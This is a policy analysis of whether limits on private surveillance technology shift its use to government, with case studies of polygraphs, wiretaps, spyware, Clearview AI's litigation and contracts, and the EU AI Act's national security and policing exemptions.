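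Congress later asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The resulting book, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. The problem is that spies are rare. In one of the book's examples, an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. Making the test less sensitive would spare most of those employees but let most of the spies pass.

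The Pentagon seems to have chosen something closer to the second option. Of the 7,616 people it screened for counterintelligence in 1997, only 176 showed a significant reaction, had an inconclusive result or disclosed something substantive. Six were denied access to secrets or had it revoked.

The Pentagon defends the polygraph less for its accuracy than for what people admit while attached to it. According to a later internal study, people made 3,903 admissions of misconduct in 2010–11, some minor and some criminal, and most of the information would otherwise have remained unknown. The test can produce such admissions even if the machine can't detect lies, as long as people believe it can. An agency therefore has good reason to keep testing, regardless of what private employers are allowed to do.

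The Energy Department, by contrast, moved to reduce its lie detector testing. After the scientific review, it adopted a standard that required a specific cause for most tests, and it expected to test far fewer people, the Congressional Research Service (2007) reported. The department's testing had grown when Congress required it, and the private ban was in force during both changes.

### Weaker rules for public employees

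In the private tests the act still allows, an examiner may not ask about religion, politics, sexual behaviour or union membership, and the person can stop at any time. The act doesn't give federal applicants these rights. The Pentagon's 1997 report gave examples of the polygraph's usefulness, including an applicant who admitted involvement with the International Socialist Organization and was not selected. A private employer could no longer have asked about that in a polygraph test.

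The general rules for federal lie-detector tests also weakened, but for a separate reason. A government personnel manual had set conditions for testing most civil servants, such as written consent and relevant questions. Officials withdrew it in 1995 as part of a drive to cut regulations, and by 2006 nothing comprehensive had replaced it. Agencies still needed approval to screen ordinary civil servants, but the FBI and CIA were outside that system.

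Congress gave up part of the exemption in 1995, when it passed a law extending the act's protections to the staff of its own offices. The rules were published in the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Protection from Polygraph Testing* (1996). The executive agencies that ran most federal tests remained exempt.

### Wiretaps

Private detectives in the United States once tapped phones for suspicious spouses and business rivals. Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 made it a federal crime for most people to tap a call without the consent of someone on the line. It also banned making, selling or advertising devices designed mainly for secret interception. Telephone companies, public officials and government contractors can still have such devices for their normal business, so manufacturers could keep making them for those buyers.

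The same statute allowed police to tap phones with a court order. A judge must find probable cause that the target is involved in a listed crime, and investigators must explain why ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. The federal courts publish a count of these orders every year.

Judges approved 174 wiretap orders in 1968, when only state authorities used the new power, and 816 in 1971. The annual number fell below 600 by the end of the 1970s, peaked at 4,148 in 2015 and dropped below 2,500 in the early 2020s. These totals exclude national security wiretaps, which have a separate legal process.

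The power to seek court orders explains the early rise much better than displacement does. If Congress had given police that power without banning private taps, the official count would still have risen from zero. Part of the rise was probably existing wiretapping that entered the count for the first time, since police had tapped phones for decades, often secretly and on doubtful legal authority.

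Later changes in police wiretapping don't track the private ban either. The ban stayed in force throughout, but police wiretap orders fell in the 1970s and rose in the following decades, when most were for drug investigations. In 1994 Congress also directly expanded the state's technical capacity by requiring telephone companies to build their networks so that police could carry out authorised taps.

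In terms of oversight, wiretapping is nearly the opposite of the polygraph case. The 1968 law required a judge's approval and a published count for police wiretaps, which had often had neither. Government use grew, at least according to official figures, while the formal controls on it became stronger.

### Spyware sold only to states

Commercial spyware can secretly take over a phone, copy its messages and turn on its microphone. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware, says it sells only to vetted government agencies, and it needs export licences from Israel's defence ministry. There was never a large lawful private market for a product like this, because secretly breaking into someone's phone is a crime in most countries. Private buyers have still obtained cheaper programs for spying on a partner or relative.

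The market for spyware sold only to governments still grew. NSO said in 2021 that it had 60 customers in 40 countries. Researchers and journalists have found evidence of its Pegasus spyware on the phones of reporters, lawyers and opposition politicians in several countries, including Mexico and Poland. Limiting buyers to governments did little to protect these people, because governments were the main suspects in the hacking.

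A leakage rate makes little sense for spyware, because there was hardly any lawful private use to remove. Governments also had a strong reason of their own to buy it, because encryption had made ordinary wiretaps less useful and spyware reads messages on the phone before encryption or after decryption.

The state-only policy may nevertheless have shaped the industry. A vendor that can't sell to companies or individuals must find more government buyers to grow, and an export licence may reassure a hesitant buyer. To estimate that effect, a researcher would need to compare such a vendor with a similar one that has a large, lawful private business, but it is hard to think of an example.

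US policy has since put limits on government buyers. In November 2021, the Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO. In March 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14093 barred federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by foreign governments. The order doesn't ban all commercial spyware or bind state or local police.

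In September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel. Officials paused the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with the order. ICE lifted the pause at the end of August 2025, so the order delayed the purchase by most of a year but did not prevent it.

### Comparing the three

The polygraph is the clearest case of private use falling while state use stayed fairly level, at least at the Pentagon between 1997 and 2002. Federal use grew later because of spy cases, a hiring drive and orders from Congress. Police wiretapping and government use of spyware both rose overall, but wiretapping rose after police gained a new legal power, and spyware use grew without a private market having closed.

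None of the three cases therefore shows a large shift toward state use. They are stronger evidence against such a shift for polygraphs than for technologies in general, partly because polygraph testing is slow. In the early 1980s, a federal test took an examiner between an hour and a half and four hours, so an agency that wanted twice as many tests needed roughly twice as many examiner hours. Spyware vendors can supply another government with much the same software, and most AI products are closer to spyware in this respect.

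The rules also differed in whom they restricted. The polygraph act restricts employers, who were the customers, and leaves examiners free to look for other work. The wiretap law's device ban and the export controls on spyware restrict sellers and leave government as their main lawful customer. This gives those sellers a much stronger reason to pursue public contracts, so limiting whom an AI company may sell to is more likely to push risky capabilities toward the state than limiting what private employers may do with its product.

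## Did the limits on Clearview AI move facial recognition to government?

Clearview AI is close to a direct test, because the restriction fell on a seller and left government as its main lawful customer. Until 2020, the New York start-up's users included shops and banks as well as police. It now gives access to its face database only to government agencies and their contractors, and its federal contracts have grown since the change. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act was a major reason the private sales ended, but there is little evidence that it also caused the federal growth.

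### How the product works

Clearview's software collects, or "scrapes", photographs from public websites, including social media. It measures the face in each photograph and stores the measurements as a string of numbers, called a template or "facial vector". When a police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software makes a template of that face and searches its database for similar ones. According to *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, the officer gets back the other photographs of that person, with links to the websites where they appeared. A search can therefore reveal the stranger's name, and sometimes their friends, religion or politics.

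The Illinois act's definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs but includes scans of face geometry. The act therefore doesn't cover copying someone's holiday picture, and people sued over turning the face in it into numbers.

Unlike a store, Clearview can't realistically get the signed releases that the act requires, because it has no contact with the people whose pictures it scrapes. The act also forbids private entities to sell or otherwise profit from a person's biometric identifiers, even with that person's consent. For a company whose main product is a database of strangers' faces, the act is close to a ban unless an exemption applies.

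Clearview relied on the act's contractor exemption, section 25(e), which applies to a company "when working for" a state agency or local government. The clause doesn't mention federal agencies, although they have become some of Clearview's most important customers.

### Clearview gives up its private customers

In February 2020, BuzzFeed News analysed leaked logs of who had used Clearview's product. People at 2,228 police forces, other public bodies and companies in 27 countries had run nearly 500,000 searches. More than 200 of these organisations were companies, including Walmart, Bank of America and Macy's. Macy's was a paying customer, but most companies and public bodies had only used free trials, which usually lasted 30 days.

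By then an Illinois resident, David Mutnick, had sued Clearview under the act, in January 2020, and asked a federal judge for an injunction. Clearview answered in May that it was cancelling the account of every customer not associated with law enforcement or another government body. It argued that the judge didn't need to intervene because it was taking voluntary steps to comply with the act, as BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition* (2020) reported.

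A court filing of this kind is good evidence that the act drove Clearview out of the private market, though the act probably wasn't the only cause. Clearview had received bad publicity since January, and large websites had demanded that it stop scraping them. Macy's said it had ended its contract with Clearview in January, four months before the filing.

Clearview also cancelled all accounts in Illinois, including those of public bodies that the act exempts. More than 105 Illinois entities, most of them local police departments, had used the product. The Illinois secretary of state's office, the Chicago and Naperville police and the Macon County sheriff had together run about 14,000 searches. The five heaviest private users that BuzzFeed News named had run a little over 15,000. So the lawsuit first removed almost as much known government use as known private use.

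### The 2022 settlement

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, brought its own case in an Illinois state court on 28 May 2020, together with several organisations representing groups such as survivors of domestic violence. The two sides settled in May 2022. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals in the United States access to the database, whether paid or free. The ban does not cover access that meets the act's consent rules or falls under one of its exemptions, and it can end if a change in the law would allow private access.

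The agreement also bars Clearview from serving private entities in Illinois and the state's own state and local agencies, such as the Chicago police, for five years, until May 2027. Clearview can still work for federal agencies, including their Illinois offices, such as the FBI's in Chicago. It can also work for state and local agencies elsewhere, and for contractors supporting any of the agencies it is allowed to serve.

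PYMNTS's *Facial Recognition Developer Clearview AI Agrees to Limit Database Sales* noted that Clearview could still sell to banks, which the Illinois act exempts, and 46 financial institutions had tried the product by early 2020. But Clearview doesn't seem to have sold banks access to its database after the settlement, since Hamilton found that its only customers then were government agencies and their contractors.

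The settlement also restricted some government use outside Illinois. According to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* (2022), Clearview had to stop giving free trials to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge. Such trials had been common. In the leaked logs, more than 30 New York City police officers had run over 11,000 searches, the most of any organisation, although the department had no contract with Clearview. Officers in Raleigh, North Carolina, signed up for trials even after their department had banned the product. Ending the trials gave police chiefs more control over a tool some hadn't known their officers were using.

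Illinois residents also gained the right to opt out by sending Clearview a photograph of themselves. The company must then try to block pictures of them from all search results, including those that police see. The law therefore reduced what police could find by regulating their supplier, even though it doesn't bind the police themselves. Few people are likely to opt out, though, because they must know about Clearview and send it another picture of their face.

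### Deleting the templates and making them again

Paragraph 6 of the settlement requires Clearview to delete every face template that existed before it stopped serving private customers. But the company may create the same templates again while it operates under one of the act's exemptions or complies with the consent rules.

Clearview stated in the agreement that it was already operating under an exemption. The ACLU and its fellow plaintiffs accepted that the company would re-create the templates, or had already done so, and agreed that this would not break the settlement. Since paragraph 6 covers only templates, Clearview could keep the photographs and run its software on them again. The new templates could be nearly the same strings of numbers as the deleted ones, making the same faces searchable again.

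Deleting the old templates changed the database's legal position much more than its contents. The date of a template matters because of the contractor exemption. Clearview made the old templates while serving Macy's as well as the police, so it would have had trouble arguing that it made them only as a government contractor. It could make that argument about templates created after its last private customer left.

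Even the deletion was delayed, because other lawsuits required Clearview to preserve evidence. The settlement let it store the old templates until those duties ended, provided that it stopped using them within 14 days of the court's order. Once the duties ended, it had 14 days to delete the templates.

Paragraph 6 may be the most important part of the agreement for the question of displacement, because it made the protection of the whole database depend on the company's choice of customers. If Clearview began selling to shops again, it would risk claims over the whole database, not just those searches, because plaintiffs could argue that it was no longer building the database as a government contractor. This gives Clearview a strong legal reason to keep selling only to government, even when a private customer would pay more.

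### What government bought

Public bodies were already using Clearview widely before it left the private market. BuzzFeed News listed 1,803 publicly funded American agencies whose employees had used or tested it before February 2020, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The list may contain errors. When BuzzFeed News contacted the agencies, 337 confirmed that their employees had tried Clearview, 210 denied it and 1,159 didn't respond.

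Federal officers were among the heaviest users. ICE had run more than 8,000 searches, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) almost 7,500 and the FBI 5,700. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that four federal departments had used Clearview.

Few later search counts are available. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, told the BBC in March 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches. That is about twice the total in the 2020 logs, which also included searches by companies and foreign users, but it is the company's own figure.

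| Date | Federal buyer | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | ICE | $224,000 |
| December 2021 | FBI | $18,000 |
| June 2025 | CBP | $45,000, in two orders |
| September 2025 | ICE | $3.75 million committed, up to $9.2 million in total |
| February 2026 | CBP | $225,000 for 15 one-year licences |
| September 2026 | Interior Department | Six accounts planned, no price published |

These figures are for individual purchases rather than yearly totals. The 2020 figure comes from The Verge's *ICE just signed a contract with facial recognition company Clearview AI*, and the FBI order appears in the federal procurement database, FPDS (2026). 404 Media reported ICE's September 2025 purchase, based on the procurement record. Biometric Update, a trade publication, described the CBP orders, and Will (2026) covered the Interior Department's plan in *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing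 and murdered persons*.

The purposes of the contracts have widened as their value has grown. ICE began a paid pilot in June 2019 to investigate child sexual exploitation. Its 2025 contract also covers assaults on law enforcement officers, according to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*. CBP's first two orders in 2025 were for Border Patrol sectors in Spokane and Yuma, but its 2026 licences went to the National Targeting Center and to intelligence units, for work that included "tactical targeting".

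Contract dates don't always show when an agency began using Clearview. The Interior Department announced in September 2026 that it intended to buy six accounts, mainly for cases of missing and murdered Indigenous people. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the department's Bureau of Indian Affairs had already been using the product for months. Another part of the department, the US Park Police, tested Clearview in April 2020 and stopped using it that June.

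### A payout that depends on government sales

The ACLU settlement didn't resolve the other lawsuits. A federal court in Illinois combined claims on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face is or was in the database, with extra claims for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. The Illinois claims were the most dangerous for Clearview because the act sets minimum payments. If only a million Illinois residents had won $1,000 each, Clearview would have owed $1 billion. The district court accepted an estimate that the company was worth about $225 million in January 2024.

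Clearview couldn't pay anything close to that, so its lawyers and the class's lawyers agreed to give the class a share of the company instead. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this new arrangement a "future stakes settlement". The class would receive the equivalent of 23% of Clearview as of September 2023, worth an estimated $52 million. Later investment could dilute the stake.

The payment would come if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. Otherwise, a retired judge overseeing the settlement could sell the stake to someone else. The judge also had until 30 September 2027 to demand cash instead, equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the court's final approval in March 2025.

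Since Clearview's customers were government agencies and their contractors, the cash option would have paid the class with money from public contracts. A 17% share of the $3.75 million that ICE committed in September 2025 would be about $640,000. Two class members objected that their compensation would grow with the surveillance the lawsuit was meant to stop.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, threw out the settlement on 13 July 2026 because nobody had separately represented the people who would get the least. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares, residents of the other three states five, and everyone else one. The case went back to the district court, where the parties can negotiate again. Hamilton found nothing inherently wrong with paying the class through a stake in Clearview, so a new agreement could still include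 one.

Some of the original plaintiffs' lawyers had proposed continuing to litigate even if that bankrupted Clearview. Bankruptcy might have ended access to the product for the police and everyone else, although a buyer could have taken over the database. A settlement that keeps the company in business therefore helps preserve a government capability, even if it doesn't move any private use to government.

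### Did the rule cause the growth?

Lee Wolosky, one of Clearview's lawyers, said the company would make "no changes to its current business model" after the 2022 settlement, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU* (2022). Wolosky had an interest in presenting the deal as a victory, but the claim seems narrowly accurate. Clearview had told a court two years earlier that it was leaving the private market, so by 2022 there was little left to change. The more useful comparison is with 2019, before anyone had sued.

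Police were already Clearview's main market in 2019, when state and local departments made up most of its paying customers. The five heaviest private users that BuzzFeed News named accounted for about 3% of all searches in the logs. Including other companies would raise that share, but most of them had only used free trials. Losing its private customers therefore probably freed up little of Clearview's computing power and few of its salespeople.

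Clearview was nevertheless trying to expand in retail, banking and gaming, and a small company shut out of those markets may put more effort into selling to government. There are some signs that Clearview did. Around the time it cancelled its private accounts, it was talking to state and federal bodies about using face recognition to trace people exposed to COVID-19, though the pandemic explains that plan at least as well as the lawsuit does. In early 2022, Ton-That said the company would concentrate on marketing to federal agencies that year, as The Record's *Clearview AI agrees to block US commercial access* (2022) reported. But Clearview had been running thousands of searches for federal officers since before 2020, so it already had reason to see those agencies as promising customers.

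The lawsuits may even have reduced government sales at first. A memo from the class case, quoted by Biometric Update, said that Clearview had depended on investors' money and government contracts, both of which "had dried up during the litigation". The memo was explaining why the company couldn't pay more, so it may have emphasised the bad news. Still, displacement would have increased government contracts after Clearview lost its private customers, and the memo suggests they became scarcer.

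Clearview's prices give no sign that it was selling spare capacity cheaply to government either. Before the lawsuits, Chicago's police paid $49,875 for 30 users over two years, or about $830 per user per year. In 2026, CBP paid $15,000 per licence per year, roughly 18 times as much. Part of the difference may come from a larger database, more generous terms or an early discount for Chicago. We would also expect a higher price if Clearview had to recover its costs from fewer customers.

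The largest federal purchase in the table came more than five years after Clearview left the private market. Immigration enforcement budgets had risen sharply by then, and Schiff (2026), in *ICE and CBP Weapons Spending Report*, found a surge in the two agencies' spending on weapons in 2025. ICE had been paying for Clearview since 2019 and had added a new purpose for the searches. With much more money, it would probably have bought more licences even if Clearview had still been selling to private companies such as Macy's.

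Nobody could calculate a leakage rate for Clearview with any confidence. Later search counts don't separate federal from local users, and no similar company kept its private customers, so there is nothing to compare Clearview with. City bans on police use of face recognition, which were unrelated to the Illinois act, also held down government use in some places.

Most clearly, the act did much to close a nationwide private market for searching strangers' faces, which could have grown far beyond the 15,000 or so searches we can count. It also led Clearview to lose its public customers in Illinois and, through paragraph 6, gave the company a lasting reason to keep selling to government. The act may have made Clearview pursue federal agencies somewhat harder, but the contract records can be explained without this.

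Better evidence may come after May 2027, when the five-year ban on Clearview serving Illinois agencies ends. If police departments there return to Clearview soon afterward, comparing them with similar departments in other states could show how much the litigation had reduced government use.

### What a government contract protects after Thomas v. Cornerstone

Clearview's legal position depends on how far the contractor exemption extends. An Illinois appeals court addressed this question on 28 April 2026 in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services*. Tiara Thomas had sued Cornerstone, her former employer, over a time clock that scanned workers' fingerprints. Cornerstone, which provides housing and support to people with disabilities, argued that it was exempt as a government contractor. It received between 60% and 73% of its revenue from the Illinois Department of Human Services.

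The court held that a company can have private clients and still use the exemption. It also had to interpret the phrase "when working for." Perkins Coie's *BIPA's Government Contractor Exemption* (2026) explains that the company must have a government contract, and the alleged violation must fall within the scope of the work under that contract.

Cornerstone argued that "when" means "during the time that", so a company would be exempt for as long as it held any government contract. The judges rejected this because it would protect everything such a company did, including work with no connection to government, according to Legal Newsline. Cornerstone also complained that, under the judges' reading, a company would be exempt for only some of its work, but the judges replied that it could get its workers' consent.

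Under the ruling, a face recognition company can't use a small contract with a county sheriff to avoid the act when it scans shoppers for a supermarket. Such contracts were the simplest way to abuse the exemption, and they are now a much weaker legal defence, at least in Illinois courts that follow the decision.

The ruling doesn't stop a company from moving its whole business to government. It may even encourage that, because a company that can't get consent from the people it scans now has no protection for private sales, while its government work can still be exempt. The ruling also doesn't stop a company from serving both private and government customers and running a separate, exempt database for government. Because the case concerned a state contractor, it left open whether section 25(e) protects work for federal agencies.

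The decision could also make it harder for Clearview to defend the templates it re-created under paragraph 6. The settlement allows the company to create them "at a time when it operates" under an exemption, which resembles the reading of "when" that the court rejected. After *Thomas*, Clearview would probably have to show that creating the templates was part of its work for a state or local agency. It could reply that agencies pay for access to a database, so building the database is the work. A plaintiff could answer that no agency asked for a template of one particular Illinois resident's face, and that Clearview built the collection for itself and rents it to paying agencies.

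The ACLU and its fellow plaintiffs can't bring that claim while Clearview keeps to the settlement, because they promised not to sue over its existing business practices. Other Illinois residents made no such promise, and the federal class action that includes them has been open again since July.

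## Does the EU AI Act give risky uses a way out through government?

The EU's AI Act offers a way out through government, but a narrower one than the Illinois biometrics law does. A face recognition company that stops selling to shops and works only for local police may avoid the Illinois law. In the EU it would still have to comply, because the AI Act covers ordinary police work. To be fully exempt, it would have to work only for armed forces and intelligence services.

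The Act bans a few practices outright and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders and police use. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document how the systems work and show that the systems are accurate and secure. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the EU has postponed most of the high-risk requirements until December 2027, so the Act has had little time to shift risky uses toward government.

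### What Article 2(3) exempts

*Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the provision, includes Article 2(3) and Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Recitals don't create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

Article 2(3) leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, no matter who a state entrusts with the work. A government that hires a company to track terrorists therefore keeps the same freedom as one that uses its own staff.

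The exemption for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes matters most in practice. Because of the word "exclusively", a vendor can't exempt an ordinary product by finding one intelligence service to buy it. The exemption also applies only "in so far" as a system serves those purposes, so the Act treats the sale of a product separately from each use of it. An intelligence service can therefore use a commercial product without the Act covering that use, even though the company that sells it to everyone else must comply.

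The exemption also covers private bodies, so a contractor that searches footage for an intelligence service is exempt for that search, but not when it searches the same footage for a shopping centre. A contractor in Illinois is in a similar position after *Thomas v. Cornerstone*, except that the EU exemption depends on the client's purpose rather than its identity.

The last part covers systems that stay outside the EU. If a foreign company analyses footage on its own servers and sends the results to a European intelligence service, the Act doesn't apply as long as the results serve only exempt purposes. If the police also used those results to catch pickpockets, the exemption would no longer apply.

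The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) follow the same reading. In one of their examples, a company that offers a face recognition system for both law enforcement and national security must make the system comply with the Act. An intelligence agency, or a private operator working on its behalf, can still use live face recognition to gather intelligence without following the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, can settle what the exemption means.

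### One product, three customers

Suppose a company sells software that analyses footage of crowds to estimate people's moods from their faces and pick out anyone on a watch list. Its customers are a retailer, a police force and an intelligence service. The table shows what each customer must do once the high-risk duties begin.

| | Retailer watching customers | Police watching a demonstration | Intelligence service looking for terrorists |
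|---|---|---|---|
| Live search for faces | The Act doesn't ban it, but data protection law may | The Act bans it, with exceptions that need prior authorisation | Outside the Act |
| Estimating moods | High-risk, and the retailer must tell customers | High-risk, but police needn't tell the crowd if the law permits this use against crime | Outside the Act |
| Checking a face match before acting on it | Two people must confirm it | Two people must confirm it, unless EU or national law considers that disproportionate | Outside the Act |
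| Assessing the effect on fundamental rights | No duty | Must do so before using the system | Outside the Act |
| Registering the use | No duty, though the vendor must register the product | Must register it in a non-public part of the EU's database | Outside the Act |

At the first step, the vendor has the most duties. It must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the Act's requirements, before selling to the retailer. The retailer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

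A retailer may not use AI to read its employees' moods, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) reported in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* that the ban would also stop companies from tracking customers in stores to analyse their buying intentions. That conflicts with the Commission's guidelines, which limit the ban to workplaces and education.

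Selling to the police doesn't free the vendor from any of these duties, and the police can take on a vendor's duties themselves. If they buy a program that isn't high-risk and change its purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the Act treats them as its provider.

The Act restricts live face recognition more strictly for police than for shops. Its ban covers only searches for law enforcement purposes in places open to the public. Shops are constrained mainly by older data protection law, which generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. So this ban gives vendors no reason to replace their retail customers with police forces.

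At the third step, the intelligence service has no duties under the Act, but the vendor still does. The service buys the same tested and documented product as the retailer, and may then use it in ways the police could not. The Act would exempt the vendor only for a separate version supplied exclusively for national security.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, doubts that many vendors will use the national security exception to avoid the Act. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Vogiatzoglou argues that a company selling to both national security and other customers would have to maintain two products, which might not be profitable. The Act's requirements are fairly basic, so avoiding them would save the company little.

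Suppose, for illustration, that complying costs the vendor €1 million a year, and that it earns €6 million a year from shops and police forces and €1.5 million from one intelligence service. Dropping the shops and police forces to escape the Act would save it €1 million a year but lose it €6 million. If it kept them and built a second, exempt version for the intelligence service, it would still have to pay to make the first version comply.

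A company has fewer options if the Act bans its product. The Act forbids anyone to build or expand a face recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview AI did. A European company with that business model couldn't comply by testing its product more carefully or by switching to police customers. It could escape the AI Act only by working exclusively for intelligence services, and even then data protection law would probably apply to its scraping.

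### When an exempt system comes back

Under Recital 24, the Act also applies when someone uses a military or intelligence system for policing, humanitarian work or another civilian purpose, even temporarily. Whoever uses it this way must make sure it complies, and the Commission's guidelines add that they must check this before the new use begins.

Suppose the intelligence service has commissioned its own version of the crowd software, and the police borrow it for a football match. The police need evidence about how the vendor trained and tested it. That evidence may be classified, or the vendor may never have produced it because it had no duty to. If the police follow the rules, they might have to give the system back.

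It is less certain whether police would follow these rules. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, think a repurposed military system would probably be high-risk and need a conformity mark, but they ask what guarantees that anyone will obtain one. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights network EDRi, who thinks a check at this stage comes too late because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or what assumptions they built in.

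Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disagreed that military AI lacks rules. Defence systems must already meet procurement, certification and operational standards, which he called "de facto mandatory". But those standards may not test for what matters in civilian life. A system that is good at spotting armed men near a front line could still be bad at telling a frightened football fan from a violent one.

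Police may also be able to avoid the Act's rules by working with foreign partners. Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI while cooperating with EU police or courts, provided they offer adequate safeguards for people's rights. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, warns of "data-laundering" in *Automating Authority*, its study of police and border AI. A European force could send data to Interpol, the international police organisation, whose analysis platform doesn't have to comply with the Act, and then use the results. Statewatch objected that the Act leaves unclear who judges the safeguards. The Commission's guidelines give that task to the authorities that supervise police AI, and Recital 22 makes the European police responsible for using the results lawfully.

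### National security or public security?

The exemption depends on purpose, so a police force could claim it by describing its work as national security. Maggiore and colleagues warned that police with national security concerns could freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations or political protests. Statewatch agrees that national security work by the police would be exempt, but expects it to be more complicated in practice.

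The Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, as the annotations in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* show. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act covers all such work. The guidelines use the Court of Justice's definition of national security, which covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic political, economic or social structures, such as terrorist attacks. Road safety and the running of the courts don't count as national security.

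An ordinary climate march doesn't seem to meet that standard. Terrorism is harder to classify, because preventing an attack is both police work and a matter of national security. The Court distinguishes a serious present or foreseeable threat from the general, permanent risk of crime and unrest. Vogiatzoglou points out that a vendor can't apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't know what threats its customers will face.

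A member state will therefore usually be the first to decide which side of the line a case falls on. A broad claim could stand for years before anyone challenged it in court, especially if the people under surveillance never found out.

### The data-retention rulings

The main legal objection to Article 2(3) comes from two judgments that the Court of Justice gave on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that made telecommunications companies give the intelligence agencies their customers' traffic and location data, which show whom people contacted, when and from where. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data.

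Several governments argued that EU privacy law didn't apply to the laws, because they protected national security, which the EU treaties leave to member states. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. Its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that a law requiring private companies to store data or hand them over is subject to EU privacy law, even when its purpose is national security.

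The Court ruled out the general and indiscriminate collection of everyone's data as a routine measure. But a state that faces a serious and genuine threat, either present or foreseeable, can order companies to store everyone's data for a limited time. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order, and its decision must be binding. The state can also have the data analysed automatically in the same circumstances.

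Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national security exception to what governments do without private help. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, however, exempts both public and private bodies. On this view, EU legislators tried to give member states by statute the wider exemption the Court of Justice had refused them, and a future judgment could narrow it again.

That outcome is far from certain. The Court was deciding how far existing privacy laws reached, while the AI Act is a new law that explicitly exempts private contractors. Governments could argue that if legislators were free not to regulate AI at all, they were also free to regulate only part of it. A challenger would need to show that the EU's treaties or its Charter of Fundamental Rights require the wider scope. Constantino and van der Linden make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. They argue that legislators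 chose to exempt national security and that the treaties did not force them to.

The 2020 judgments also limit the exemption's effect, because the AI Act leaves data protection law in force. Suppose a government ordered our retailer to run the crowd software and send any matches to the intelligence service. The AI Act might not apply, but EU privacy law very probably would, because a private company would be processing its customers' data. The government would then have to show that the order was necessary and proportionate, but not that anyone had tested the software for accuracy, which is the sort of protection the AI Act adds.

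### Lighter rules for police and border agencies

The Act applies to police and border agencies but gives them exceptions to several of its rules. The best known exceptions let police use live face recognition to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in 16 listed types of crime.

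Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing the searches. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the results. They must also notify the supervisory authorities of each use.

Statewatch notes that the Act's ban on live face recognition covers only law enforcement, so border control can still use it.

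The Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools is closer to a private-only rule. A vendor that sold mood-reading software to employers lost that market in February 2025, but can still sell the software to police and border agencies. But the ban also covers public employers and state schools, and the vendor can still sell to other private customers, such as shops. So if its sales to police grow, we can't assume that the ban was the cause.

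Police and border agencies must register their high-risk systems in the EU's database, but the main concession to them is that the public can't see their entries. A journalist could therefore look up a product sold to retailers and find nothing about a police force using something similar. Supervisors can see the entries, but other provisions protect "sensitive operational data", meaning information about criminal investigations that could harm a case if disclosed. Statewatch complains that it isn't clear who decides what counts as sensitive.

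AI systems that form part of large EU databases for policing and migration have the longest delay. They have until 31 December 2030 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). They include the systems that will screen travellers for security and immigration risks before they enter the EU. This is a delay with a fixed end, though Statewatch calls it a total exemption until 2030.

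These concessions could attract vendors, since a police contract may bring less publicity and fewer awkward questions than a retail one. But police contracts bring duties that retailers don't have, and the vendor must still build a product that complies.

### Where public bodies have more to do

The Act gives most of the state no special treatment. Its definitions of provider and deployer both include public authorities, and Recital 23 extends the rules to the EU's own institutions. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an authority that builds a scoring system to predict which families will cheat on household allowances. The authority takes on a provider's responsibilities when it puts the system into service, even though it never sells it. The Act also covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency.

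Some duties fall mainly on public bodies. They must assess how most high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them. Private companies have the same duty if they provide public services or use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. Most other private deployers, including our retailer, don't. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems, which private deployers generally don't have to do.

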